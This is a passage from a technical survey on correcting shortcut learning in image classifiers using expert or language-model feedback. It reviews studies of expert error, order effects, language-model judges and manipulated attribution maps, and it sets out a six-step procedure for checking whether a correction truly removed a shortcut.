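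Or they may have been right, and the data may be so confounded that the classifier can't reach 70% without the shortcut. If the test images contain the same shortcut, it raises accuracy on them too. In that case, 57.9% could be the better estimate of the classifier's accuracy at a clinic where the shortcut is absent.

The drop could also come from a shortage of prototypes. Each prototype counts only toward its own class, and the classifier had 12 left for seven classes. If the disputed prototype was the last one for its class, deleting it would have left the classifier with no evidence for that class, whatever the patch showed. Adding new prototypes before removing the disputed one would test this.

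The accuracy figures fit all three explanations. Tests on the model itself could help to tell them apart, for example by editing the disputed region out of the test images.

### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Bad feedback can do a lot of damage, as Bender and colleagues found on Squares. When they accepted or rejected each counterfactual image at random with equal probability, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance after one round of CFKD. By contrast, feedback from even a simple program, which used the square's location to check whether the changes fell mostly on it, improved the classifier.

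CFKD gives each rejected image its original label, so a wrong rejection adds a mislabelled image to the training set. Suppose the generator turns a dark square bright and the judge wrongly rejects the change. The training set then gains a bright square labelled "dark". With enough of these, the labels contradict one another and the classifier can't learn the rule.

A random judge is an extreme case, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when an expert gets one verdict in ten wrong or is consistently wrong. Consistent errors may be harder to notice because they can teach the classifier a coherent but incorrect rule, whereas random errors make it visibly worse.

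In the earlier example of feedback accuracy, 30 of the 100 follicle images changed the cell layers and 70 changed only the size. An expert who wrongly believes that size defines the growth stage would accept the 70 instead of the 30. If later rounds made the classifier rely entirely on size, this expert's score would rise to 100%.

Ordinary accuracy might not reveal the mistake either. Classifying the follicles by size gets 82% right, but it misclassifies every small growing follicle and every large primordial one, so average group accuracy would be only 50%.

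Choosing a round by its feedback accuracy would then favour the worst model. Even with a knowledgeable expert, the highest score from several rounds tends to be too high because it is partly due to luck. If the true rate is near 50%, a score based on 100 judgements has a standard error of about five points.

Bender and colleagues avoided this problem in their reported results. They used feedback accuracy to select a model but measured its final performance with the true labels of separate test images. A developer whose labels come from the expert who gives the feedback can't do this, because the labels may contain the same mistake.

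### Whether the order of images biases the expert

An expert's mistakes may also depend on the order in which the developer presents the images, which is called an order effect. If a session begins with many good explanations, for instance, the expert may come to trust the model and overlook later errors.

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) found in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* that people who saw the model's weaknesses early made significantly fewer errors, because they relied more on their own judgment, but they also underestimated what the model could do. Those who saw it succeed early relied on it too much. However, the participants chose which items to inspect and could not correct the model, so the study differs from a debugging session.

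#### Correcting a simulated face detector

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs, with boxes around what a system had supposedly identified as faces. One group could add and delete boxes and believed that the system learned from these corrections between rounds. The other group only recorded whether each result was right. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%.

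The order had no significant effect on trust. But people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whichever order they saw. Making corrections accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust (generalised eta squared = 0.049) and 3.5% of the variation in estimated accuracy (0.035). Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember errors better when they have to fix them.

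The same researchers found weaker evidence for this in a follow-up. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) covers 107 people, some from the earlier study, who all saw a system with a constant accuracy of 80%. Correcting boxes had no significant effect on people's trust or estimates of accuracy, but those who corrected them were more likely to think the system had got worse.

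The follow-up also included a text task in which people could change the words that counted as evidence for a topic, and doing so did not lower their opinion of the system. The researchers' explanation is that fixing an obvious error draws attention to a failure, while choosing words feels more like teaching the system one's own view. Marking shortcuts probably involves some of both, since a watermark is plainly irrelevant to a diagnosis but the skin around a lesion may be relevant.

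#### A larger test within and between sessions

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 713 participants in total, designed to resemble explanatory debugging more closely. Each image contained one heavily blurred face and a box that supposedly explained why the model had detected the face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Some boxes fitted the face exactly, some covered a quarter of it and some missed it.

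The first experiment tested for order effects within a session. All 359 participants saw the same 40 images, with 60% of the boxes correct. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed constant.

The second experiment, with 354 people, tested for effects between sessions. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. After a short pause for a fake update, everyone saw the same second session, in which 60% of the boxes were correct.

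The table gives the main comparisons. "Rising", "constant" and "falling" describe the model's accuracy over the experiment. The last column shows the difference between two groups divided by their pooled standard deviation.

| Measure | Groups | Averages | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a session: overlap with the true face when the model's box was wrong | Falling, constant | 0.70, 0.67 | 0.3 |
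| Within a session: overlap with the model's wrong box on difficult images | Rising, falling | 0.19, 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Within a session: rating of the model, from 1 to 7 | Rising, falling | 3.06, 3.13 | Under 0.1 |
| Between sessions: overlap with the true face when the model's box was wrong | Rising, falling | 0.68, 0.70 | 0.2 |
| Between sessions: overlap with the model's box on all images | Rising, falling | 0.63, 0.61 | 0.2 |
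| Between sessions: rating of the model, from 1 to 7 | Rising, falling | 3.38, 3.34 | Under 0.1 |

The clearest effect was on difficult images with wrong boxes, where people who had seen many errors early stayed less close to the boxes than people who had seen few. The difference was only 0.05, but even perfect corrections would have overlapped with the wrong boxes by 0.125 on average, because half of those boxes covered a quarter of the face. Between sessions, the order had no significant effect on agreement with the model. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that the model has changed.

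The overall quality of the corrections hardly varied. The average overlap with the true face was 0.75 or 0.76 in every group of the first experiment and 0.78 in every group of the second. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a significant obstacle to this kind of debugging.

That conclusion is reasonable for easy visual tasks, but it may not extend to specialist ones. The classifier was fictitious, so nobody trained a model on the corrections to see whether the small differences mattered. Finding a face also requires no expertise, and the clearest effect appeared only when the face was hard to find. A dermatologist deciding whether a pattern in a lesion matters may face similar difficulty with most images. But specialists may also rely more on their own knowledge and be less swayed by the model.

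### Replacing the expert with another model

An automated expert doesn't get tired and can judge thousands of images. It can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

#### A language model that judges concepts

Enouen and Galhotra used GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model from OpenAI, in place of the students who had tested CBDebug. They gave it a description of the task and the name of each concept in Post-hoc CBM, and asked it to classify the concept as spurious or not. The instructions defined a spurious concept as one that is not a physical or anatomical attribute of the object and that may be associated with the label only because of bias in the dataset.

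They used this feedback on four datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which the classifier sorted by hair colour, with gender as the shortcut. For the ISIC skin images they report AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, for which guessing gives 50%. All figures are percentages:

| Dataset and measure | Uncorrected | Concepts removed, no retraining | CBDebug |
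|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 8.7 | 6.5 | 51.3 |
| CelebA, average accuracy | 76.2 | 19.9 | 68.7 |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 25.8 | 2.5 | 58.3 |
| MetaShift, worst-group accuracy | 84.5 | 79.6 | 87.5 |
| ISIC, AUROC | 39.3 | 41.7 | 58.0 |

On Waterbirds and MetaShift, the results are close to those from the students' feedback, which gave 51.9% and 89.3%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 42.6 points, while average accuracy fell by 7.5. Part of that drop was avoidable, since reweighting the images without altering them gave better results on both measures (53.3% and 73.9%).

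On average, the language model removed more concepts than the students did. This may help explain why worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 2.5% after its removals without retraining, compared with 13.9% after the students' removals. Retraining made up for the drop here, but a language model that removes too many concepts could also remove core features.

Much of the automated expert's belief comes from the developer's instructions. A rule that treats only the object's attributes as relevant works for birds, but it would wrongly exclude snow from a classifier of winter scenes. The language model also judged the concepts by name, without seeing which images activated them. Enouen and Galhotra set it to give the same answer every time, so repeating a question would not have revealed any uncertainty.

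#### A critic and a judge

Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, use a model that can examine the images. A human expert writes a short description of each class, and the program turns the descriptions into masks for individual images:

1. It selects the training images that the classifier is most confident about, since a shortcut often makes an image easy to classify. In a set of knee X-rays, 56% of the selected images contained a shortcut, compared with 25% of a random selection.
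2. It computes an attribution map for each image and keeps only the positive values. It then divides the image into a fixed number of regions according to where those values cluster.
3. A vision-language model, the critic, receives the image, the regions, the correct label and the expert's description. It explains in words whether each region is relevant.
4. A language model, the judge, turns each explanation into a yes-or-no verdict, guided by examples of human verdicts.
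5. The irrelevant regions become masks, and the developer fine-tunes the classifier with RRR.

In the knee X-rays, the shortcut was a hospital tag, which appeared in 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. Koebler and colleagues tried three models as critic and judge. "Verdict accuracy" is how often a region that they rejected actually contained part of the tag:

| Critic and judge | Verdict accuracy | Gain in worst-group accuracy (percentage points) |
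|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 |

Better judges led to larger gains. Even GPT-4o-mini helped, although most of the regions it rejected did not contain the tag. Random verdicts ruined the classifier in the CFKD experiment, so the same error rate can have very different effects. This is probably because a wrong CFKD verdict can add a false label to the training set, while a wrong mask only discourages the classifier from using some pixels, which does little harm if they show an empty corner of the X-ray.

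Verdict accuracy also leaves out any tags the critic missed, so a score of 100% doesn't mean the masks were complete. A hospital tag is easy to spot, and the critic was not supposed to judge which part of the knee mattered, which is where a specialist's knowledge would count most.

In the skin lesion experiment, the critic rejected every region outside the lesion, including regions without the coloured bandages that served as the shortcut. This could remove shortcuts that nobody had noticed, such as shadows, but it would also discourage the classifier from using the surrounding skin, even if that skin were informative. One badly worded description could affect the masks for all 1,024 images.

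Koebler and colleagues asked 18 data scientists who were familiar with medical imaging to check the results. The data scientists agreed with the choice of regions in 88% of cases and preferred the explanations after correction in 86%. Their approval is a useful check on obvious errors, but they were not clinicians and may have shared the critic's assumptions about what matters. Koebler and colleagues also acknowledge that experts may struggle to put some of their knowledge into words, particularly patterns they recognise intuitively.

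### Safeguards and their limits

#### Several experts and a measure of disagreement

Asking more than one expert is the simplest protection against individual mistakes. If three experts each misjudge 10% of concepts independently, a majority vote is wrong for only 2.8% of them (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But experts with the same training may share the same wrong belief, and a vote only makes that belief look more certain. It helps to include someone from a different background, such as a technician who knows how the images were made.

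The developer can show each expert the images in a different random order, so that order effects within a session tend to cancel out. Using new experts in each session would avoid effects between sessions, but those experts would not see how the model had responded to their own corrections. Since Pesenti and colleagues found little effect between sessions, keeping the same experts is usually the better choice.

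Disagreement shows where the corrections are least secure. The simple percentage of matching verdicts can mislead, because two people who reject few concepts will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two experts each reject 20% of the concepts and agree on 82% of them. Chance alone would give 0.2² + 0.8² = 68%, so κ = (0.82 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.44. That is much less impressive than 82%.

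In the CBDebug sessions, expert agreement on MetaShift was 82.4% for image patches but only 44.8% for words. Retraining still improved the models on average, so the developer doesn't need to discard all the feedback when experts disagree. The developer can apply the corrections that experts agree on and show them more example images for the rest.

#### An "unsure" option

CBDebug and CFKD require a yes-or-no verdict, which forces an expert to guess in doubtful cases. An "unsure" button would keep those guesses out of the training data. With CFKD, the developer could leave out the doubtful image, while with RRR, the mask could contain a value between 0 and 1. The penalty squares this value, so a mask of 0.5 applies a quarter of the full penalty for the same gradient.

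The drawback of an "unsure" option is that the doubtful cases may include the shortcuts that matter most. The expert can easily reject the coloured patches in the skin archive, but will find it harder to reject a colour cast that accompanies a disease. If the expert is often unsure, the developer needs a better explanation or a different expert. The option also does not catch the expert's confident mistakes.

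#### Images the expert never saw

To test whether a correction generalises, the developer can have the expert mark some extra images and keep them out of training. If the model's attention to the marked regions falls sharply in the training images but hardly changes in the held-out ones, the model has fitted only the images it was trained on. More masks or a concept-level correction may then help.

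This test won't reveal an expert's wrong belief, because the same expert marked both sets. To find one, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the expert's view of the image, such as biopsy results for skin lesions. The images should also come from a different source, or they may contain the same shortcuts. To compare models from several rounds, a second expert who made none of the corrections can score them, ideally without knowing which round produced each model.

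#### A warning when a correction conflicts with the data

Proto-RSet's warning is useful because the developer gets it before changing the model. Developers using other methods can do something similar by comparing the training loss before and after a correction and asking the expert to look again if the loss rises sharply. How large a rise should prompt this review is a matter of judgement, since too strict a limit blocks useful corrections and too loose a limit lets harmful ones through.

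Such a warning can appear for either a core feature or a strong shortcut, because removing either will raise the loss. The more reliable a shortcut is in the training data, the more likely its removal is to trigger the warning. A wrong correction can also produce no warning, because the loss may hardly change if an expert rejects a core feature and a shortcut can take its place. A warning is therefore a reason to collect more evidence about the disputed feature before deciding whether to remove it.

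## Testing whether the reasoning was repaired or the symptom hidden

After a correction, the attribution maps usually no longer highlight the region the expert marked. The correction may have repaired the model, so that its predictions no longer depend on the shortcut, or only masked the problem, so that the explanation looks corrected but the predictions still depend on the shortcut. (Masking here is unrelated to the masks that experts draw.) A clean map is weak evidence of repair, especially after a correction such as RRR, which trains the network to produce clean maps.

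### A flat gradient with total dependence

Let s be 1 if a skin picture contains a coloured patch and −1 if it doesn't, and suppose that a classifier's score for "benign" is

f(s) = tanh(10s)

The tanh curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The classifier's score is almost exactly 1 with a patch and almost exactly −1 without one, and nothing else affects it.

The slope of this function is 10(1 − tanh²(10s)). At both s = 1 and s = −1 it is about 0.00000008, and RRR squares it, so the penalty is practically zero. A gradient map would be blank at the patch. Yet flipping s from 1 to −1 flips the output, changing the score by 2. Nearly all of that change happens close to s = 0, where the slope reaches 10. No training picture has half a patch, so RRR never penalizes the slope there.

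Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this by penalising the largest gradient within a certain distance of each training image, allowing only the marked pixels to change. The choice of distance matters because, in the example, searching up to 0.5 from s = 1 finds a slope of only 0.002, while searching up to 0.9 finds a slope of 4.2. Finding the true maximum is impractical for a large network, so they approximate it, for instance by trying random changes. Models trained with their method made 20% fewer test errors than those trained with the best earlier methods.

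An older remedy is to smooth the whole model. If the 10 in the formula were 0.5, the slope at s = 1 would be 0.39 and the penalty would reflect it. But smoothing also limits how sharply the model can respond to core features. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) reports that common penalties on a model's weights often suppress core features along with shortcuts. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) avoid the need for strong smoothing by changing the marked pixels during training and requiring the prediction to stay the same. This directly targets the model's dependence on those pixels.

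### Changing the map without changing the prediction

Real networks can also produce misleading maps. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, took an image x and an arbitrary target map t, then searched for a slightly altered image x′ that minimised

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the explanation, g is the network's output and γ sets the balance between the terms. The first term pulls the map toward the target, and the second keeps the output the same. In one case, a picture of a dog produced the map of a cat. They tried this on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, including LRP. The maps closely resembled their targets, the predicted class never changed, and the alterations were hardly visible.

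Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to the curvature of the surface that images with the same output form in the space of possible images. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it can change the gradient's direction a lot. When they computed the maps with a smoothed version of the network, which has less curvature, they recovered the original explanations.

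*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a developer can manipulate explanations arbitrarily by training the model, instead of changing the image. Realistic images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all pixel combinations. Two models can give the same outputs everywhere on that surface while their gradients in directions leading away from it differ completely.

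Both studies manipulated explanations on purpose, but a developer who wants an accurate map could still get a misleading one from RRR. Training lowers the penalty in whatever way is easiest, and flattening a few gradients may be easier than learning to recognise a lesion. The proof also suggests a better test, which is to compare the model's predictions for a skin picture with a patch and the same picture without one. Both pictures are realistic, so adjusting the gradients away from the surface can't hide a difference between the predictions.

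### When relevance and reliance come apart

Pahde and colleagues measured both relevance and reliance in the same networks. They inserted the words "Clever Hans" into 10% of the melanoma training images, varying the size, position and rotation. After one round of correction, they inserted the text into every test image. These are the results in percent:

| Network | Correction | Relevance on the text | F1 with text inserted | F1 on original images |
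|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 76.3 | 7.7 | 79.0 |
| | RRR | 12.0 | 39.2 | 77.7 |
| | CDEP | 78.4 | 7.2 | 79.0 |
| | P-ClArC | 76.1 | 7.6 | 78.1 |
| | A-ClArC | 75.5 | 12.5 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-18 | None | 37.6 | 39.0 | 82.1 |
| | RRR | 16.9 | 70.4 | 79.1 |
| | CDEP | 22.2 | 60.9 | 81.6 |
| | P-ClArC | 33.6 | 38.9 | 81.8 |
| | A-ClArC | 38.4 | 52.9 | 80.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 63.9 | 38.8 | 84.7 |
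| | RRR | 24.6 | 65.8 | 83.3 |
| | P-ClArC | 62.5 | 38.7 | 84.4 |
| | A-ClArC | 65.6 | 72.4 | 81.4 |

On VGG-16, RRR removed 84% of the relevance on the text, but the gap between the two F1 scores shrank only from 71.3 points to 38.5, about half its original size. An expert who looked only at the maps would have thought the repair nearly complete.

A-ClArC had the opposite result on EfficientNet-B0. The relevance on the text rose slightly, while the F1 score with text inserted rose from 38.8% to 72.4%, the best result for that network. An expert would probably have rejected this correction. The mismatch may arise because the text still affects the class scores but no longer favours melanoma over the other classes.

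The pattern also appears with a real shortcut. On the hand X-rays, RRR cut VGG-16's relevance on the "L" marker from 29.6% to 9.6%, but the F1 score with markers inserted rose only from 61.4% to 66.1%, compared with 77.4% on the original images. Each combination has only one result, so small differences mean little. The inserted objects may also have covered useful parts of the images again.

#### Chest X-rays with a reversed correlation

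In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) looked for a link between good saliency maps and good predictions. In one task, networks had to recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from two hospitals. One hospital supplied 90% of the enlarged-heart images in the training set but only 10% of those in the test set. In the other task, pneumonia was correlated with the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and this correlation was reversed in the test set.

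The table gives the AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5, and the overlap between the gradient map and the expert's mask, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Training | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
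| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

GradMask, which penalises gradients outside the mask, produced the best pneumonia maps, but its predictions were no better than guessing. ActDiff produced the best pneumonia predictions, although its maps overlapped with the masks slightly less than those from ordinary training. ActDiff trains the network to represent an image the same way whether or not the pixels outside the mask are shuffled. The adversarial method has a similar aim but uses a second network to detect any remaining difference.

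On artificial images where the shortcut was a small box, better maps did go with better predictions. The box was entirely outside the mask, whereas a change of hospital or viewing direction can affect the whole X-ray, including the lungs, so a network can focus on the right organ and still use the wrong evidence. The datasets were small and the correlations extreme, and Viviano and colleagues caution against concluding that maps and generalisation are never related.

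#### Training on masked images or penalising the map

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) compared different uses of the same mask. They placed items of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a particular type of background, or a tint over the whole image.

Training the network on extra images showing only the clothing raised its average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points when the shortcut was random. Constraining the attribution map raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points, although it increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points. Dembinsky and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

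The advantage of clothing-only images was clearest for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, which a mask can remove. It was weaker for tints, because the tint also covers the clothing. In one network with a coloured square, a combination of methods improved accuracy, reduced reliance on the square and moved the map toward the clothing. But the new map was worse at predicting which pixels would affect the output when replaced, so the map seems to have changed more than the network's behaviour did.

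These results come from artificial images. The researchers chose the strength of each correction using the same test images on which they report accuracy, so the gains are probably somewhat too high for all the methods. Penalising explanations did help in some settings, but improved maps were a poor guide to how much it had helped.

### Where a shortcut can persist

A network's last layer can ignore a shortcut that earlier layers still detect. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), which relies on this. They first trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had the matching background. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on birds on a plain grey background. It had learned to recognise birds, but the background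 usually outweighed that evidence.

On the standard Waterbirds dataset, retraining the last layer with DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. The earlier layers didn't change, so whatever they had encoded about the background was still there.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to skin images, some of which had coloured patches. Some units responded to the lesion, others to the patch, and a third kind to the patch if there was one and otherwise to the lesion. DFR dropped many of the patch units but kept some of the mixed ones. Because it gives each unit a single weight, it couldn't keep a mixed unit's response to lesions while removing its response to patches. This evidence comes from activation maps, which Le and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate.

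Shortcuts are not necessarily confined to one layer. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that earlier parts of a network mostly encode the shortcut, while later parts lose information about the core feature that correcting the last layer can't restore.

A shortcut can also survive in a related concept, as when "beach" replaced "sea", or in a feature nobody marked. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out that most analyses of attribution maps assume people can see the shortcut. An expert can mark a ruler but may not notice a slight difference in contrast between two scanners.

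### A test procedure in six steps

The developer should set aside test images not used for training or choosing settings, and run each test on the uncorrected model as well. The first two tests measure predictions directly. If the model fails them, it makes sense to correct it again before going further.

#### 1. Insert and remove the shortcut

The developer adds the shortcut to images that lack it, removes it from images that contain it, and counts how many predictions change in each direction. The test also needs a control edit of the same size, like the artificial skin that Nauta and colleagues painted onto images. Removing the shortcut must leave no clue behind. Kirichenko and colleagues note that when they replaced a handwritten digit with a black square, the network could still mistake the blank area for a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

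A more thorough version shows the model each kind of evidence alone. Dembinsky and colleagues calculate

foreground preference = accuracy with only the object − accuracy with only the shortcut

The developer should look at both accuracies as well as the difference between them (the preference). If a correction lowers the first accuracy from 60% to 50% and the second from 70% to 30%, the preference rises from −10 to 20 points, even though the model has become worse at recognising the object.

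If pasting the patch into 200 images changes none of the predictions, the true rate of change is probably below 1.5%. This is good evidence that the predictions don't depend on this form of the shortcut in images like these. But a real patch may look different from a pasted one, and the model may have switched to another shortcut that this test wouldn't detect.

#### 2. Score every combination of class and shortcut

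Group scores can reveal problems that a single worst-group figure hides. These are the accuracies that Le and colleagues report for the skin classifier:

| Group | Before | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The group that was worst before the correction improved by 21.4 points. But benign lesions without patches then became the worst group, so the lowest group score rose by only 13.3 points.

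In the last two rows, a pasted patch made almost no difference to accuracy on malignant lesions before retraining. Afterward, accuracy was 12.8 points higher with a patch, which shouldn't happen if the classifier ignores patches. A plausible explanation is that the network can tell pasted patches from real ones. Only malignant images had pasted patches in the small set used for retraining, so the paste marks may have become a new shortcut.

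Passing this test means the model does well on every group that the developer has defined and that has enough images. A score from a group of two images, as in some of the validation sets Delzer and Bender used, is almost meaningless. A model can also rely on a shortcut without losing much accuracy. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports finding such cases by combining attribution maps across many images, so explanations can still reveal a shortcut after a model has passed the first two tests.

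#### 3. Use an explanation method that played no part in training

If the developer corrected the model with a gradient penalty, a gradient map is the check least independent of that correction. In the tanh example, the gradient at s = 1 is practically zero, but setting s to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. A method that covers the patch and measures the effect would therefore detect that the model still depends on it.

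The choice of explanation method also makes a difference in practice. Dembinsky and colleagues used gradients in training and then checked the networks with six explanation methods. Improvements were similar with the three gradient-based methods, but weaker and less consistent with LIME, SHAP (which estimates how much each region adds to the prediction) and occlusion (which covers regions one at a time).

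The developer should first try the explanation method on a model with a known shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) does this for explanations based on named concepts. The researchers trained models with a shortcut planted at four rates. As the models relied on it more, their accuracy on clean images fell, so the importance assigned to real concepts should have fallen too. With the paper's own method, this importance correlated with clean accuracy at 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. None of the three versions of Post-hoc CBM tracked the change reliably on both datasets.

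If several different kinds of explanation agree, the correction probably didn't just flatten one kind of explanation map. They may still all miss the same problem, such as a tint that covers the lesion along with the rest of the image.

#### 4. Probe the internal features

The developer can find out what the network still represents by recording its internal features for a set of images and training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether each image contains the shortcut. Each class should contain equal numbers of images with and without the shortcut, or the probe might learn to recognise benign lesions instead. A second probe can test for the core feature, as in the experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues.

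A probe reveals what information is available, which may differ from what the model uses. Suppose the shortcut changes three internal features by Δz = (3, 0, 1), and the last layer gives them weights of w = (0, 2, 0). The effect on the class score is

w · Δz = 0 × 3 + 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0

A probe could easily detect the shortcut from the first feature, but the score doesn't depend on it. If the weights were (1, 2, 0), the same change would raise the score by 3.

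If the probe does no better than guessing, that layer probably contains no simple trace of the shortcut. A more complex probe might still find a trace there, and an earlier layer may retain one. The core probe helps the developer choose the next correction. If it works well, retraining the last layer may be enough, but if it does badly, the network needs to learn better features.

#### 5. Retrain briefly on biased data

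The developer copies the corrected model, turns off any penalties and trains the copy briefly on the original biased images, running the insertion test after each pass through the data to measure how far the shortcut has returned. Any model may eventually learn a useful shortcut, so the developer needs a baseline for how quickly it returns, ideally from a similar network with no earlier training on images that contain the shortcut.

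How quickly further training restores the shortcut depends on how strongly the features still express it. Suppose the last layer gives a shortcut feature of size z a weight of zero. One training step changes the weight in proportion to z, and the score multiplies that weight by z, so the shortcut's effect on the score after the step is proportional to z². If the feature still has a size of 3, this effect is 900 times as large as it would be if the correction had shrunk the feature to 0.1.

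There is little direct evidence on how well this test works. Pahde and colleagues kept their earlier penalties in place and did not report what happened without them. A slow return of the shortcut would suggest that it is no longer readily available inside the network, but not that it is gone for good. A fast return would mean that later updates are risky, even if current predictions ignore the shortcut.

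#### 6. Test on images from a new source

Testing on images from another hospital, camera or region can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. The heart-disease experiment by Viviano and colleagues approximates such a test. With ordinary training, the AUROC was 0.93 when the condition had no link to the hospital and 0.70 when the link was reversed. But all the images came from the same two hospitals, so a network that did well on them could still fail on images from a third.

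Good results on a new source are the best evidence that the classifier will be useful elsewhere. They don't prove that it stopped using the shortcut, because the new source may contain it too. For instance, many skin clinics use rulers. A poor result is also ambiguous, since the patients or equipment may differ in other ways. Comparing the corrected and uncorrected models on the same new images helps isolate the effect of the correction.

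### Does the shortcut have to be gone from the features?

A model can pass the tests of its predictions while a probe still detects the shortcut. Whether that counts as a repair is disputed.

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the main problem is how much weight the last layer gives to each feature, not the features themselves. Their results on Waterbirds and celebrity photographs support this. On the photographs, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. Retraining only that layer also takes just minutes and avoids P-ClArC's risk of erasing useful information along with the shortcut.

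One reason to remove the shortcut from the features is that a developer can test only some images. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while relying on very different mechanisms, one of them brittle. The mixed units in the skin classifier show how a retained feature might respond to a lesion in one picture and a patch in another. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* also suggests that networks with clean features are more robust, although they make more errors on data where the shortcut always matches the class.

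Last-layer retraining can also fall short when the features are poor. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make a network rely more on shape and less on texture. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on those images produced 81.4%. However, the network trained from scratch was less accurate on ordinary photographs (60.3%) than the one with the retrained last layer (65.1%). *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that ordinary training favours the shortcut in a simple kind of problem, so the last layer may not have good core features to use.

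The removal of a shortcut is difficult to verify. Lee, Liu and colleagues say that a claim about a model's internal mechanism should be specific enough for a test to disprove it, and that many current claims aren't. Changing one internal feature often affects several behaviours, and the same change can have different effects on similar inputs. A claim such as "inserting a patch changes fewer than 2% of predictions" is much easier to test than "the shortcut is gone".

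*ShortcutProbe* (2025) finds directions in the model's internal features that lead to shortcut-based predictions, then retrains the model to make its predictions insensitive to them. It does not require removing every trace of the shortcut. The result depends on having a varied set of images in which to find the shortcuts.

How much removal matters depends largely on what happens to the model next. If the classifier will stay fixed and see images like those in the tests, it is reasonable to accept predictions that ignore the shortcut, provided the insertion, group and new-source tests all show that they do. The standard should be higher if another hospital will fine-tune the model on its own images, because even a short period of training could restore a shortcut that the features still encode. The developer should then supply the masks or forbidden patches with the model so that the hospital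 can keep applying the correction during training.
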